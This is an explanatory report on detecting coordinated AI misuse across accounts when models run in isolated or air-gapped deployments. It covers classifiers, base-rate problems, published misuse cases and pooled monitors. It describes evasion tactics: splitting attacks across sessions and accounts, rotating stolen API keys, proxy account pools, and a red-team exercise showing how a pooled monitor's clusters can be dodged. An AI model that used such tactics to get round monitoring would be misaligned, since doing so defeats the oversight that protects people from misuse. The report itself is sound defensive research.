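# Detecting coordinated AI misuse when models run in isolated local deployments

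## Where a model runs and who can see its use

Coordinated misuse of an AI model is harmful use that one actor, or several acting together, spread across many accounts so that no single account reveals the scheme. Developers, the companies that train models, look for it by comparing the activity of different customers. This is called cross-customer detection, and it requires records from all those customers in one place. Some customers, though, run a model as an isolated deployment, meaning that its developer receives no record of what users ask or what the model answers. The strictest isolated deployments are air-gapped, with no network connection to the outside world. Google made its Gemini models generally available in an air-gapped form in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Amazon announced in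 *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) that customers could run Anthropic's Claude inside their own data centres.

Suppose someone asks a model to write a message that appears to come from a hospital's IT department and tells staff to confirm their passwords. The request is suspicious but proves little, since hospitals commission such messages to train their own employees. Now suppose the developer runs the model on its own computers, and five different customers send this request in one afternoon, in nearly the same words. Each customer can find only its own request, but the developer can find all five, and five unrelated organisations are unlikely to have planned the same training exercise for the same day. The developer can then check whether the accounts share a payment method, read what else they asked for, and suspend them.

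If the five requests are instead made at five air-gapped sites, the developer sees none of them. The administrators of each site can still find one request, and they have the same innocent explanation for it. Nobody learns that there were five unless administrators from different sites happen to share what they found.

A milder form of the problem exists when models run on their developers' own computers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its safety systems evaluate each interaction individually for customers whose prompts the company does not store. Some harmful intentions become clear only across several interactions, and OpenAI gives coordination across accounts as an example.

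### What a record contains

A prompt is what the user sends to the model, and an output is what the model sends back. An account is the identity under which requests reach the service. Accounts don't match people one to one, because a customer may hold many accounts and an account may have many users. A log is a stored record of requests and outputs. Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as its time, account and length.

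By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them. It classes account details, billing information and usage statistics separately, as system data. Under zero data retention, the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering the request, but it can still keep some metadata. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers for customers with such an arrangement. If the five password messages had all set off the same classifier, a developer in that position could not reread them, but it might still know that five accounts had triggered the classifier on the same afternoon.

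A misuse classifier is a program that reads a prompt, an output or both and estimates how strongly the text matches a forbidden category. Amazon Web Services' *Example configurations, results, and scores* describes a typical format, in which each category gets a severity score between 0.0 and 1.0 and the customer chooses the threshold for a violation. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent requests.

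Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is very cheap because it reuses numbers that the model computes anyway while writing its answer. The simplest version of the calculation is

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x stands for those internal numbers, w and b are values that the classifier learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The estimate changes with each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, so an exchange that starts innocently can cross the threshold halfway through. In training, the researchers averaged the score over a run of consecutive tokens, which keeps one odd word from marking a whole exchange as harmful. A slower and more accurate second stage then examines only the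 exchanges that the first stage flagged, and the system refuses only if the second stage agrees. In an earlier design with two stages, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second.

All of this happens within a single exchange. A classifier used this way is a per-account monitor, which evaluates each conversation or account separately, whereas a pooled monitor evaluates activity from many accounts together. If the password message scores about 0.4 at each of the five customers and the threshold is 0.7, the classifier flags none of them. A customer could in principle run the same classifier behind an air gap, where it would be just as accurate on each message.

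### Degrees of isolation

A model can run on the developer's own computers, on air-gapped ones, or in several arrangements between the two. In the table, "operator" means the company that manages the installed software, which may or may not be the developer.

| Where the model runs | Who can see prompts and outputs | Who can see metadata | Who can update safeguards | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
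| Developer-hosted, with storage | Customer and developer | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer-hosted, zero data retention | Customer; the developer's automated systems while they process the request, and sometimes its staff if a classifier flags it | Customer and developer | Developer | Developer |
| Third-party cloud | Customer; cloud company, for whatever it stores | Customer and cloud company | Cloud company, using the developer's new versions | Cloud company |
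| Customer's premises, with a connection | Customer | Customer; operator, for management data | Operator, over the connection | Operator, probably |
| Air-gapped | Customer | Customer | Customer, from files that someone carries in | Customer |
| Freely downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove them | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

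Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, according to its *API and data retention*. The developer also still runs the model, so it can change a classifier or close an account at any time.

When a model runs on a third-party cloud, its developer may not see prompts or outputs. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs from the OpenAI models it hosts are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft does the monitoring itself and can slow or suspend a customer's access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores traffic for certain models, does not share it with the companies that made them, and may suspend customers who break the terms. Although these deployments are isolated from the developer, the cloud company could in principle compare use across its many customers. How far it does so is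 less certain. Microsoft keeps different customers' stored prompts logically separate, with a different store for each region, and its reviewers retrieve flagged material through individual queries. These measures are sensible for privacy, but they probably make patterns across customers harder to notice.

Who can see a customer's use of a model depends on the model's developer as well as the cloud platform. Anthropic processes the data when customers use Claude through Microsoft's platform, while Amazon processes it when they use Amazon Bedrock. Two Microsoft customers may therefore have quite different arrangements if they use models from different developers.

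Once the model runs in the customer's building, even the operator may be unable to see content. AWS installs and runs Amazon's offering, but neither AWS nor Anthropic can access the workloads, according to *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026). AWS attributes this to hardware and firmware that block access by its own staff. The installation still keeps a management link to AWS's public cloud, while the customer's data stays inside, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Google's equivalent divides the work similarly. The customer buys and maintains the machines, and Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A company that manages software over a live connection can presumably replace a classifier or switch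 off a model, which is the reasoning behind those two cells of the table. Contracts could differ on what usage information the company receives over that connection.

An air gap removes the connection too. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive to the isolated network and verifies a checksum (a short code computed from the file) to confirm that the file is unaltered. Safeguards are therefore only as recent as the last delivery. This weakens one of the main attractions of classifiers, which is that they can be updated. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), for example, were designed so that developers could revise the harm categories as new threats appeared. The developer also has less power to cut off access. It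 can withhold the next update or decline to renew a contract, but the copy on site keeps running unless the software has a built-in expiry.

Developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for free download are in a similar position. *Self-Hosted Model Deployment* (Carroll and Bonet, 2024) describes a plan by the software company GitLab to let customers run models from the French developer Mistral on their own servers, with or without an internet connection, and keep every request log in their own domain. Such a site may look much like an air-gapped installation of a commercial model, but a commercial developer has a contract with each customer and knows who they are, while a publisher of downloadable weights may not know who is running them. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, adds that nobody can contain these models after release and that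 others can retrain them to get around their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by the research institute IISD, also finds misuse of such models particularly hard to prevent and trace.

### Rare misuse in heavy traffic

Most of what passes through a model is harmless, no matter who monitors it, and this makes flags hard to interpret. A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which can be far larger.

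Take a million requests, of which one in 10,000 is misuse. That makes 100 harmful requests and 999,900 harmless ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of the 100 and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag 9,999 harmless requests, so a reviewer faces 10,089 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, if b is the base rate (the share of requests that are misuse), d the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the false-positive rate, then

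share of flags that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is tiny, f has to be tiny too, or the second term in the denominator swamps the first.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer break-ins in 2000, and Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than the researchers had expected. They preferred to have human analysts sift the results rather than tune the detector until the alarms stopped, because a detector tuned that way would have missed real attacks.

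Recent misuse classifiers flag far less than 1% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system alongside real traffic and found that it flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. Those figures count all flags, right and wrong, so they are not strictly false-positive rates. At 0.05%, a million requests would produce 500 flags. If 100 of the million requests were misuse and the system caught every one, the other 400 flags would be false.

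Someone has to review the flagged requests. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review. At an air-gapped site, the reviewers would have to be the customer's own staff, and dividing the traffic among sites does not help them. If the million requests in the example were spread evenly over a hundred sites, each site would get, on average, one harmful request and about a hundred false flags. The ratio of harmful requests to false flags would be the same as before, but the person who opens the one real case could not compare it with cases from other sites.

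An air gap prevents strangers from signing up remotely, so misuse would have to come from an insider or someone who has obtained an insider's access. It is reasonable to expect a smaller share of requests to be harmful, though this is a guess about people's behavior that the air gap does not guarantee. If harmful requests are rarer, each flag is also less likely to be correct. At one harmful request in a million, the classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 11,000 false flags for every real one.

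Sending every log back to the developer would restore the comparison but defeat the purpose of isolation. Banks, hospitals and governments often choose isolated deployments because law or their own security obligations forbid them to let sensitive material leave. The question is which part of the lost detection can be recovered without giving up the isolation.

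## How developers have traced misuse across accounts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped on their own services. Much of the work behind these reports involves looking for linkage, meaning evidence that separate accounts belong to one actor or operation. Sometimes the link is direct, such as a shared payment method, but investigators often have to combine several weaker clues.

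### Distillation campaigns

The largest cases by volume are distillation campaigns, in which a company collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes three such campaigns to the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together, the campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 700 per account, which a busy office could easily reach through legitimate use.

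Individual prompts could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. This became evidence of misuse only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

The other clues differed from company to company. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at a little over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and coordinated their timing, which Anthropic interpreted as an attempt to get more work done while avoiding detection. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognize as a group, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign had over 13 million exchanges, and investigators compared the timing of its traffic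 with the company's public product plans. The campaign was still running when they found it, and nearly half its traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so the switch would be weak evidence on its own.

Shared payments and matching schedules can link accounts without identifying who controls them. Anthropic identified the companies behind the accounts using request metadata, traces of the computers involved, and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms and could confirm the attribution.

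Proxy services, which resell access to models through large networks of fraudulent accounts, make misuse harder to trace. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Such networks also spread their accounts across Anthropic's own service and third-party clouds, so on some platforms the cloud company would have held the records that Anthropic needed.

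By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives volumes for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
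| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are not a ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, for instance, but DeepSeek reached it in two weeks.

Each account in such a campaign may send few requests. During the ten days in the table, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude from its own customers, who believed they were using Moonshot's model. That averages fewer than six requests per day for each of the 5,380 accounts. A volume limit low enough to catch these accounts would also catch many ordinary users.

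When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool it had kept in reserve. The banned accounts had used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Tracing a shared pool may therefore reveal only the reseller, and investigators need further evidence to identify its customers. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them and act against all of that organization's accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country.

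Comparing accounts would have been less useful against SenseTime, another of the seven. The company bought transcripts of conversations that real users had with Claude through intermediaries, so the original requests came from people unconnected to SenseTime. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned of the purchases.

Google has reported a smaller case of the same kind, in which it identified a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning, according to TechInformed. The goal was to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English, and Google's systems countered the prompts automatically, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

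### Attacks on computer networks

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation, labeled GTG-1002, that had broken into government and infrastructure targets in several countries. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared it with 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. They matched each account's behavior to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

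GTG-1002 received a risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It stood out because its operators had Claude carry out one stage after another, from scouting a network to removing data, largely without human direction. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would not have ranked this operation above many less serious ones. Investigators could recognize how serious it was only by putting the stages together. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is now developing detection signals for this kind of automated sequence.

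Some actors deliberately divide their work. Anthropic reports that a group in northern Yemen developing guided weapons split the job across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. An Iranian operator used free accounts registered under 16 one-person organizations. Claude refused nine out of ten of this operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent once the operator broke the work into smaller pieces.

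The September report also covers several clusters of accounts that Anthropic suspects were run by members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Each cluster seemed to use its own tools and working methods, so Anthropic could not connect them through shared software. It concluded that they were parts of one operation because they had similar approaches and objectives, from collecting stolen login details to extortion. Many criminal groups work that way, so the published evidence is weaker than a shared payment method would be.

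During these break-ins, the attackers stole API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use an AI service. They used one key for about three weeks against other organizations, including a French retail chain. During that time, Anthropic's account records would have pointed to the key's legitimate owner. This was the reverse of the distillation cases because one account had two unrelated users. An investigator had to separate their activity before connecting the attacker's share to anything else. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group and contacted victims, authorities and other companies.

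Other attackers have relied more heavily on stolen access. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys, rotating among the keys so that the traffic blended in with their owners' traffic. SecurityBrief reports that in a case Google investigated, an intruder entered a victim's cloud account, switched on AI services and sought larger quotas to keep them running. Google disabled accounts and other assets connected with several such campaigns. These cases point to a problem for isolated deployments, because a customer's credentials do not prove that the customer is the one using the model.

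### Propaganda, surveillance and fraud

Sometimes the only link between accounts is what their users ask for. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false political news, using a program that always requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic lists the program and this fixed format among the indicators that other companies can use to recognize the operation. Anthropic also built new ways to detect the same behavior because it expected the person to return.

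Accounts were harder to connect in an influence campaign that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The participants shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but investigators found the same operating instructions in every workspace and identified at least four participants as staff of the group's official media outlets. Investigators would probably have missed this connection if they had checked only billing and network records, because it lay in the text that users gave the model.

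Developers can also link accounts through the software their users build. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian surveillance units. One unit mostly analyzed social media, while the other wrote tools such as a browser extension that secretly collected users' identities, but both were building software for the same central case-management system, Arman.

Network evidence varies in strength. Anthropic used shared infrastructure to tie a second group of accounts to a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents. Another investigation covered three operations by Chinese security bodies, two of which used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. Thousands of unrelated people may use the same exit point, so a match is better as a lead than as proof. Investigators could also compare the three operations' official templates, terminology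 and surveillance targets.

Coordination may be visible only outside the AI service. An operation that Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency used a single Claude account to write for about 70 fake news sites. Because there were no other accounts to compare, a developer that looked only at its own logs would have seen one customer producing a lot of articles. But the sites ran on shared hosting behind one deployment, and their owner had registered the domains within ten weeks. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

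A network of more than 20 dating apps is the clearest example of why judging exchanges separately can fail. The operators used Claude to play over 4,700 invented people, who talked with at least 25,000 users in two weeks, although the apps advertised their service as fully human. Anthropic found that Claude's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-play product and that neither the deception nor the payments could be seen in any single exchange. It banned the accounts of the operation's employees and a large set of throwaway organizations.

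OpenAI's investigations have often started with one visible part of an operation and widened from there. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led to a supposed research institute in Israel, whose website was full of copied and misattributed academic work. OpenAI banned the cluster of Russian accounts that promoted the institute. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two clusters, probably from China, that the company had banned earlier, in June 2026. One of them produced comments and images with the common message that data centers were raising families' electricity bills. Many real people hold that opinion too, so sharing it is weak evidence of coordination.

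In October OpenAI banned accounts linked to another Russian operation and to a group of fake Iranian journalists. The Russians ran a fake research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. This makes it harder to infer intent from an account, because a person can make honest requests without knowing they are part of a coordinated operation.

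Developers sometimes got their first clue from others. OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found an account producing batches of 50 political posts for a Kenyan audience. A tip from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group led to an account behind a propaganda radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes many accounts that helped North Korean workers get and keep remote jobs under false pretenses. The company discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more by exchanging intelligence privately.

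Outside help matters partly because operations use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve different AI models at different stages. The dating network, for example, used Claude for conversation and other developers' models for suggested replies and pictures, so even perfect records from one developer would have covered only part of the operation.

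### Acting on a link

Accounts can be linked without all being involved in misuse. When Anthropic investigated a Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, it connected nine accounts to the group. Eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. In another investigation, the network addresses behind an account matched those of a banned account farm, but the account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had drafted a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox, and the reseller's evasion was not evidence either way of whether that customer meant harm.

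Bans also lose their effect. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, partly through a service with zero data retention. But the platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relays. The operator returned within days, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. Anthropic argues from its biological cases that safe access requires information about accounts and institutions, and at least basic records of use.

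OpenAI banned accounts used by a scam operation in Cambodia and also blocked new registrations to try to keep the operators from returning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Banning a user does not disable software that no longer depends on the developer. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished system ran on the service's own premises with a local AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's further design work but did not affect the system already in use. Anthropic could discover the project only because the consultant did the programming on a hosted model.

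### Signals and the cases behind them

This table lists the main types of evidence in Anthropic's reports for linking accounts, and the record where an investigator would normally find each one.

| Signal | Case in which it mattered | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | Billing records |
| Network | Shared infrastructure connected two groups of accounts in a Chinese monitoring operation | Metadata |
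| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized traffic; MiniMax's traffic fitted its product plans | Metadata, compared with public information for MiniMax |
| Wording | Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt in the February distillation cases | Prompts |
| Tools | Two Iranian units built software for the same surveillance system | Prompts and outputs |
| Targets | The suspected ShinyHunters clusters had common objectives | Prompts and outputs |

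Signals of different types are stronger evidence together, and a later section explains how to test whether a resemblance could be chance. The table probably makes linkage look more reliable than it is. Developers can publish a coordinated case only after they have connected its accounts, so the table is likely to be missing campaigns whose operators kept payments, networks and wording separate. Some of these campaigns may appear in developers' records as unrelated bans, and others may have gone undetected.

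The reported cases are also a selected subset of the misuse found. Anthropic states that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. The 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues are a subset of the accounts banned for cyber misuse, selected because investigators had enough detail to classify their techniques. The study also treats each account as one actor, so a person with several accounts could be counted several times. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the study year, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Better detection may also explain part of the growth in distillation figures between February and September.

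None of these case reports gives a detection rate, so readers can't tell how much misuse developers missed. The closest evidence is a 30-day sweep in which Anthropic examined activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives some idea of how much innocent work investigators encounter even in a group selected as suspicious, but it covers only one narrow population.

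Developers also wrote these reports about their own services and have a stake in the conclusions. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and it uses the February cases to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. This doesn't make the accusations false, but outsiders cannot check the payment records or request metadata behind the distillation cases, as they can the fake news sites and social media accounts that the reports name.

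Every investigation began with activity that a service's operator could see at least some of, or with a tip that the operator could check against its own records. The reports' lack of cases from isolated deployments is therefore not evidence that misuse there is rare.

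## Why pooled data catches what separate monitors miss

Suppose 1,000 isolated sites each have a monitor that turns a week's activity into one suspicion score. At an unaffected site, the score follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. One operation then begins misusing the model at 25 of the sites, raising the score at each by one standard deviation. That increase would not stand out at any single site, since about one in six unaffected sites scores at least one in any given week. Together, the 25 scores are strong evidence of misuse if someone can work out which 25 sites to look at.

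### Adding up weak evidence

A site that checks only its own score and accepts a 1% false-positive rate must set its alarm at 2.33. An affected site reaches that level only when chance adds at least another 1.33, which happens about 9% of the time. On average, separate monitors catch two or three of the 25 affected sites and raise about ten false alarms at the other 975.

An investigator who knows that the 25 sites belong together, perhaps because the same stolen password turned up at all of them, can add their scores. The increases add up to 25. The random variation partly cancels because low scores at some sites offset high scores at others, so the standard deviation of the total is only √25, or 5. The total is therefore five standard deviations above normal, and a test with the same 1% false-positive rate detects the operation 99.6% of the time.

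More generally, suppose the investigator adds up the scores of m sites, of which j are affected, and the operation raises each affected score by μ. The total then rises by

jμ / √m

standard deviations. Each unaffected site increases m but not j, so it contributes only noise.

| Scores added together | Rise in standard deviations | Chance of detection at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One affected site | 1.0 | 9% |
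| 10 of the affected sites | 3.2 | 80% |
| All 25 affected sites | 5.0 | 99.6% |
| All 25, plus 75 unaffected sites | 2.5 | 57% |
| All 1,000 sites | 0.8 | 6% |

Adding up all 1,000 scores is less likely to reveal the operation than looking at one affected site. Pooling helps only if the affected sites can be linked to each other, although the links can miss some of them or include some innocent sites.

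Higher criticism is a statistical method for analyzing such scores when nobody knows which are affected. It grew out of a story told by the statistician John Tukey, which opens Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Higher criticism compares the number of alarms with the number that chance would produce, at many thresholds. Donoho and Jin proved that with a very large number of scores it succeeds wherever the best possible test would, even if nobody knows in advance how many scores are affected or how strongly.

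Pooling these scores alone would not help much here. The 1,000 sites would produce about 12 alarms instead of the 10 expected by chance, and the number of chance alarms typically varies by about three. A standard statistical bound shows that any test using only these scores, with a 1% false-positive rate, would detect the operation less than 15% of the time. In some cases, a test can detect that some scores are affected but not which ones, so a developer would not know which of the 1,000 sites to investigate.

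An investigator also cannot identify the linked sites by picking the highest scores. Among 1,000 unaffected sites, the 25 highest scores average about 2.3, more than twice the increase the real operation causes.

The calculation also assumes that innocent scores vary independently, which is often false. A new software release, for example, can lead many organisations to ask unusual questions in the same week. If each pair of the 25 scores has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of their total rises from 5 to 9.2. An investigator who kept the old threshold would get false alarms about 10% of the time instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate would cut detection from 99.6% to 65%.

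### Finding related requests

Payment and network records can connect the parts of an operation, as they did in several cases that developers have reported. Even when the parts share neither kind of record, they have to request what the operation needs from the model, so investigators can also look for related requests.

Software usually does this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model computes from a piece of text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If all the arrows have length one, multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and lower when they diverge. Two versions of the hospital password message from the first section would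 get a high score even if they shared few words.

Clustering sorts embeddings into groups. In a common method, k-means, an analyst chooses the number of groups and the program places that many centres in the embedding space. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The program always produces groups, even if the texts in them have nothing important in common.

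*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic uses these methods to study conversations with Claude. A model summarizes the topic of each conversation, leaving out private details. The software then clusters the summaries, and a model titles each cluster so that analysts can see what people are doing without reading their conversations. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system recovered the correct category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines.

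Clio's privacy rules limit what it can find. It discards clusters with too few accounts, so an operation that uses only a few might not appear. The published analysis of usage also excluded business customers, including those with zero data retention.

### A pooled monitor, step by step

Clustering a month of conversations can reveal an operation after the fact, but repeating the whole process for every new request would be too slow to stop one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a pooled monitor that updates its clusters as requests arrive. It handles each request in five steps:

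1. A per-account monitor rates the conversation so far from 0 (harmless) to 1 (suspicious).
2. An embedding model converts the conversation into a list of numbers.
3. The software compares that list with the centre of each existing cluster. The conversation joins the nearest cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations in order of their ratings, without duplicates, and the software adds up the highest ratings.
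5. If the sum passes a threshold and enough of the individual ratings are high, a language model reviews the new request alongside the most suspicious related conversations. It then allows or refuses the request. A request that is suspicious by itself, but not enough for automatic refusal, also goes to this review.

The fourth step adds up the scores of messages in the same cluster, like the linked sum in the worked example. The five password messages scored about 0.4 each, and all stayed below the per-account threshold. If the threshold for the sum were 1.5, the fourth message would bring the total to about 1.6 and trigger a review. The reviewing model is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

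Comparing a request with cluster centres is also much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The pooled monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

Brown and colleagues tested the pooled monitor on attacks whose parts came from separate accounts. They used exercises from hacking competitions as a stand-in for real cybercrime and mixed them with recordings of AI agents doing harmless work. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate was the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something. The per-account monitor used for comparison ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, so the test mainly measures the value of seeing related conversations.

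| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Per-account | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Pooled | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Per-account | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Pooled | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Per-account, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Pooled, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the pooled monitor could catch 85% of attacks with less than half as many false positives as the per-account monitor. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. The researchers report that the pooled monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but we can't tell how quickly from the table because the two traffic levels have different false-positive rates.

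These error rates would be a serious problem for a real service. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse something in about 400 of the harmless conversations. Misuse is probably much rarer than that on most services, so an even larger share of the monitor's refusals would be mistakes.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. It flagged their harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, whereas a longer history within the same conversation helped only at first. Activity in other sessions also helped it flag ordinary attempts to get around the model's safeguards, because people tended to reuse variations of the same attempt. The exercise showed that parts of one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review,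 and that ambiguous conversations could stay in a cluster's memory and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to reduce both problems, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence from it.

### A test on real chat traffic

Khilar (2026, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*) studied distillation campaigns in a harder setting, where payment, network and device records have failed to connect the accounts and the developer has only their requests. The data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with each anonymized network address treated as one account. Khilar developed several monitors on about a million messages, then froze the designs and ran them once on 17 later weeks of data not used in development. Researchers who keep adjusting a monitor on the same data can fit it to quirks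 of that data, and a test on new data helps reveal this.

The monitors first summarize the topics of each account's requests for the week and subtract what was typical in the previous four weeks. This leaves each account a with a list of numbers, yₐ, that describes how it departs from normal. The most robust monitor also removes the current week's common trend and then calculates, for each pair of accounts a and b,

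similarity = (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|)

which is near 1 if both accounts depart from normal in the same direction, even if one departs much further than the other. The software looks for a group of accounts with high similarities, measures how concentrated their requests are, and compares the result with the scores of groups from past weeks.

Each simulated campaign had 50 colluding accounts, each sending about as many requests as an ordinary user. In the weeks of data not used for development, the three main monitors caught 86–100% of simple campaigns focused on one subject. They raised false alarms in at most about 2% of the small test populations without a campaign, against a target of 1%. Per-account monitors, which Khilar tested on the development data, caught almost none of these campaigns. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts that one monitor flagged were colluding,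 but it found only 12–31% of the accounts in the campaign.

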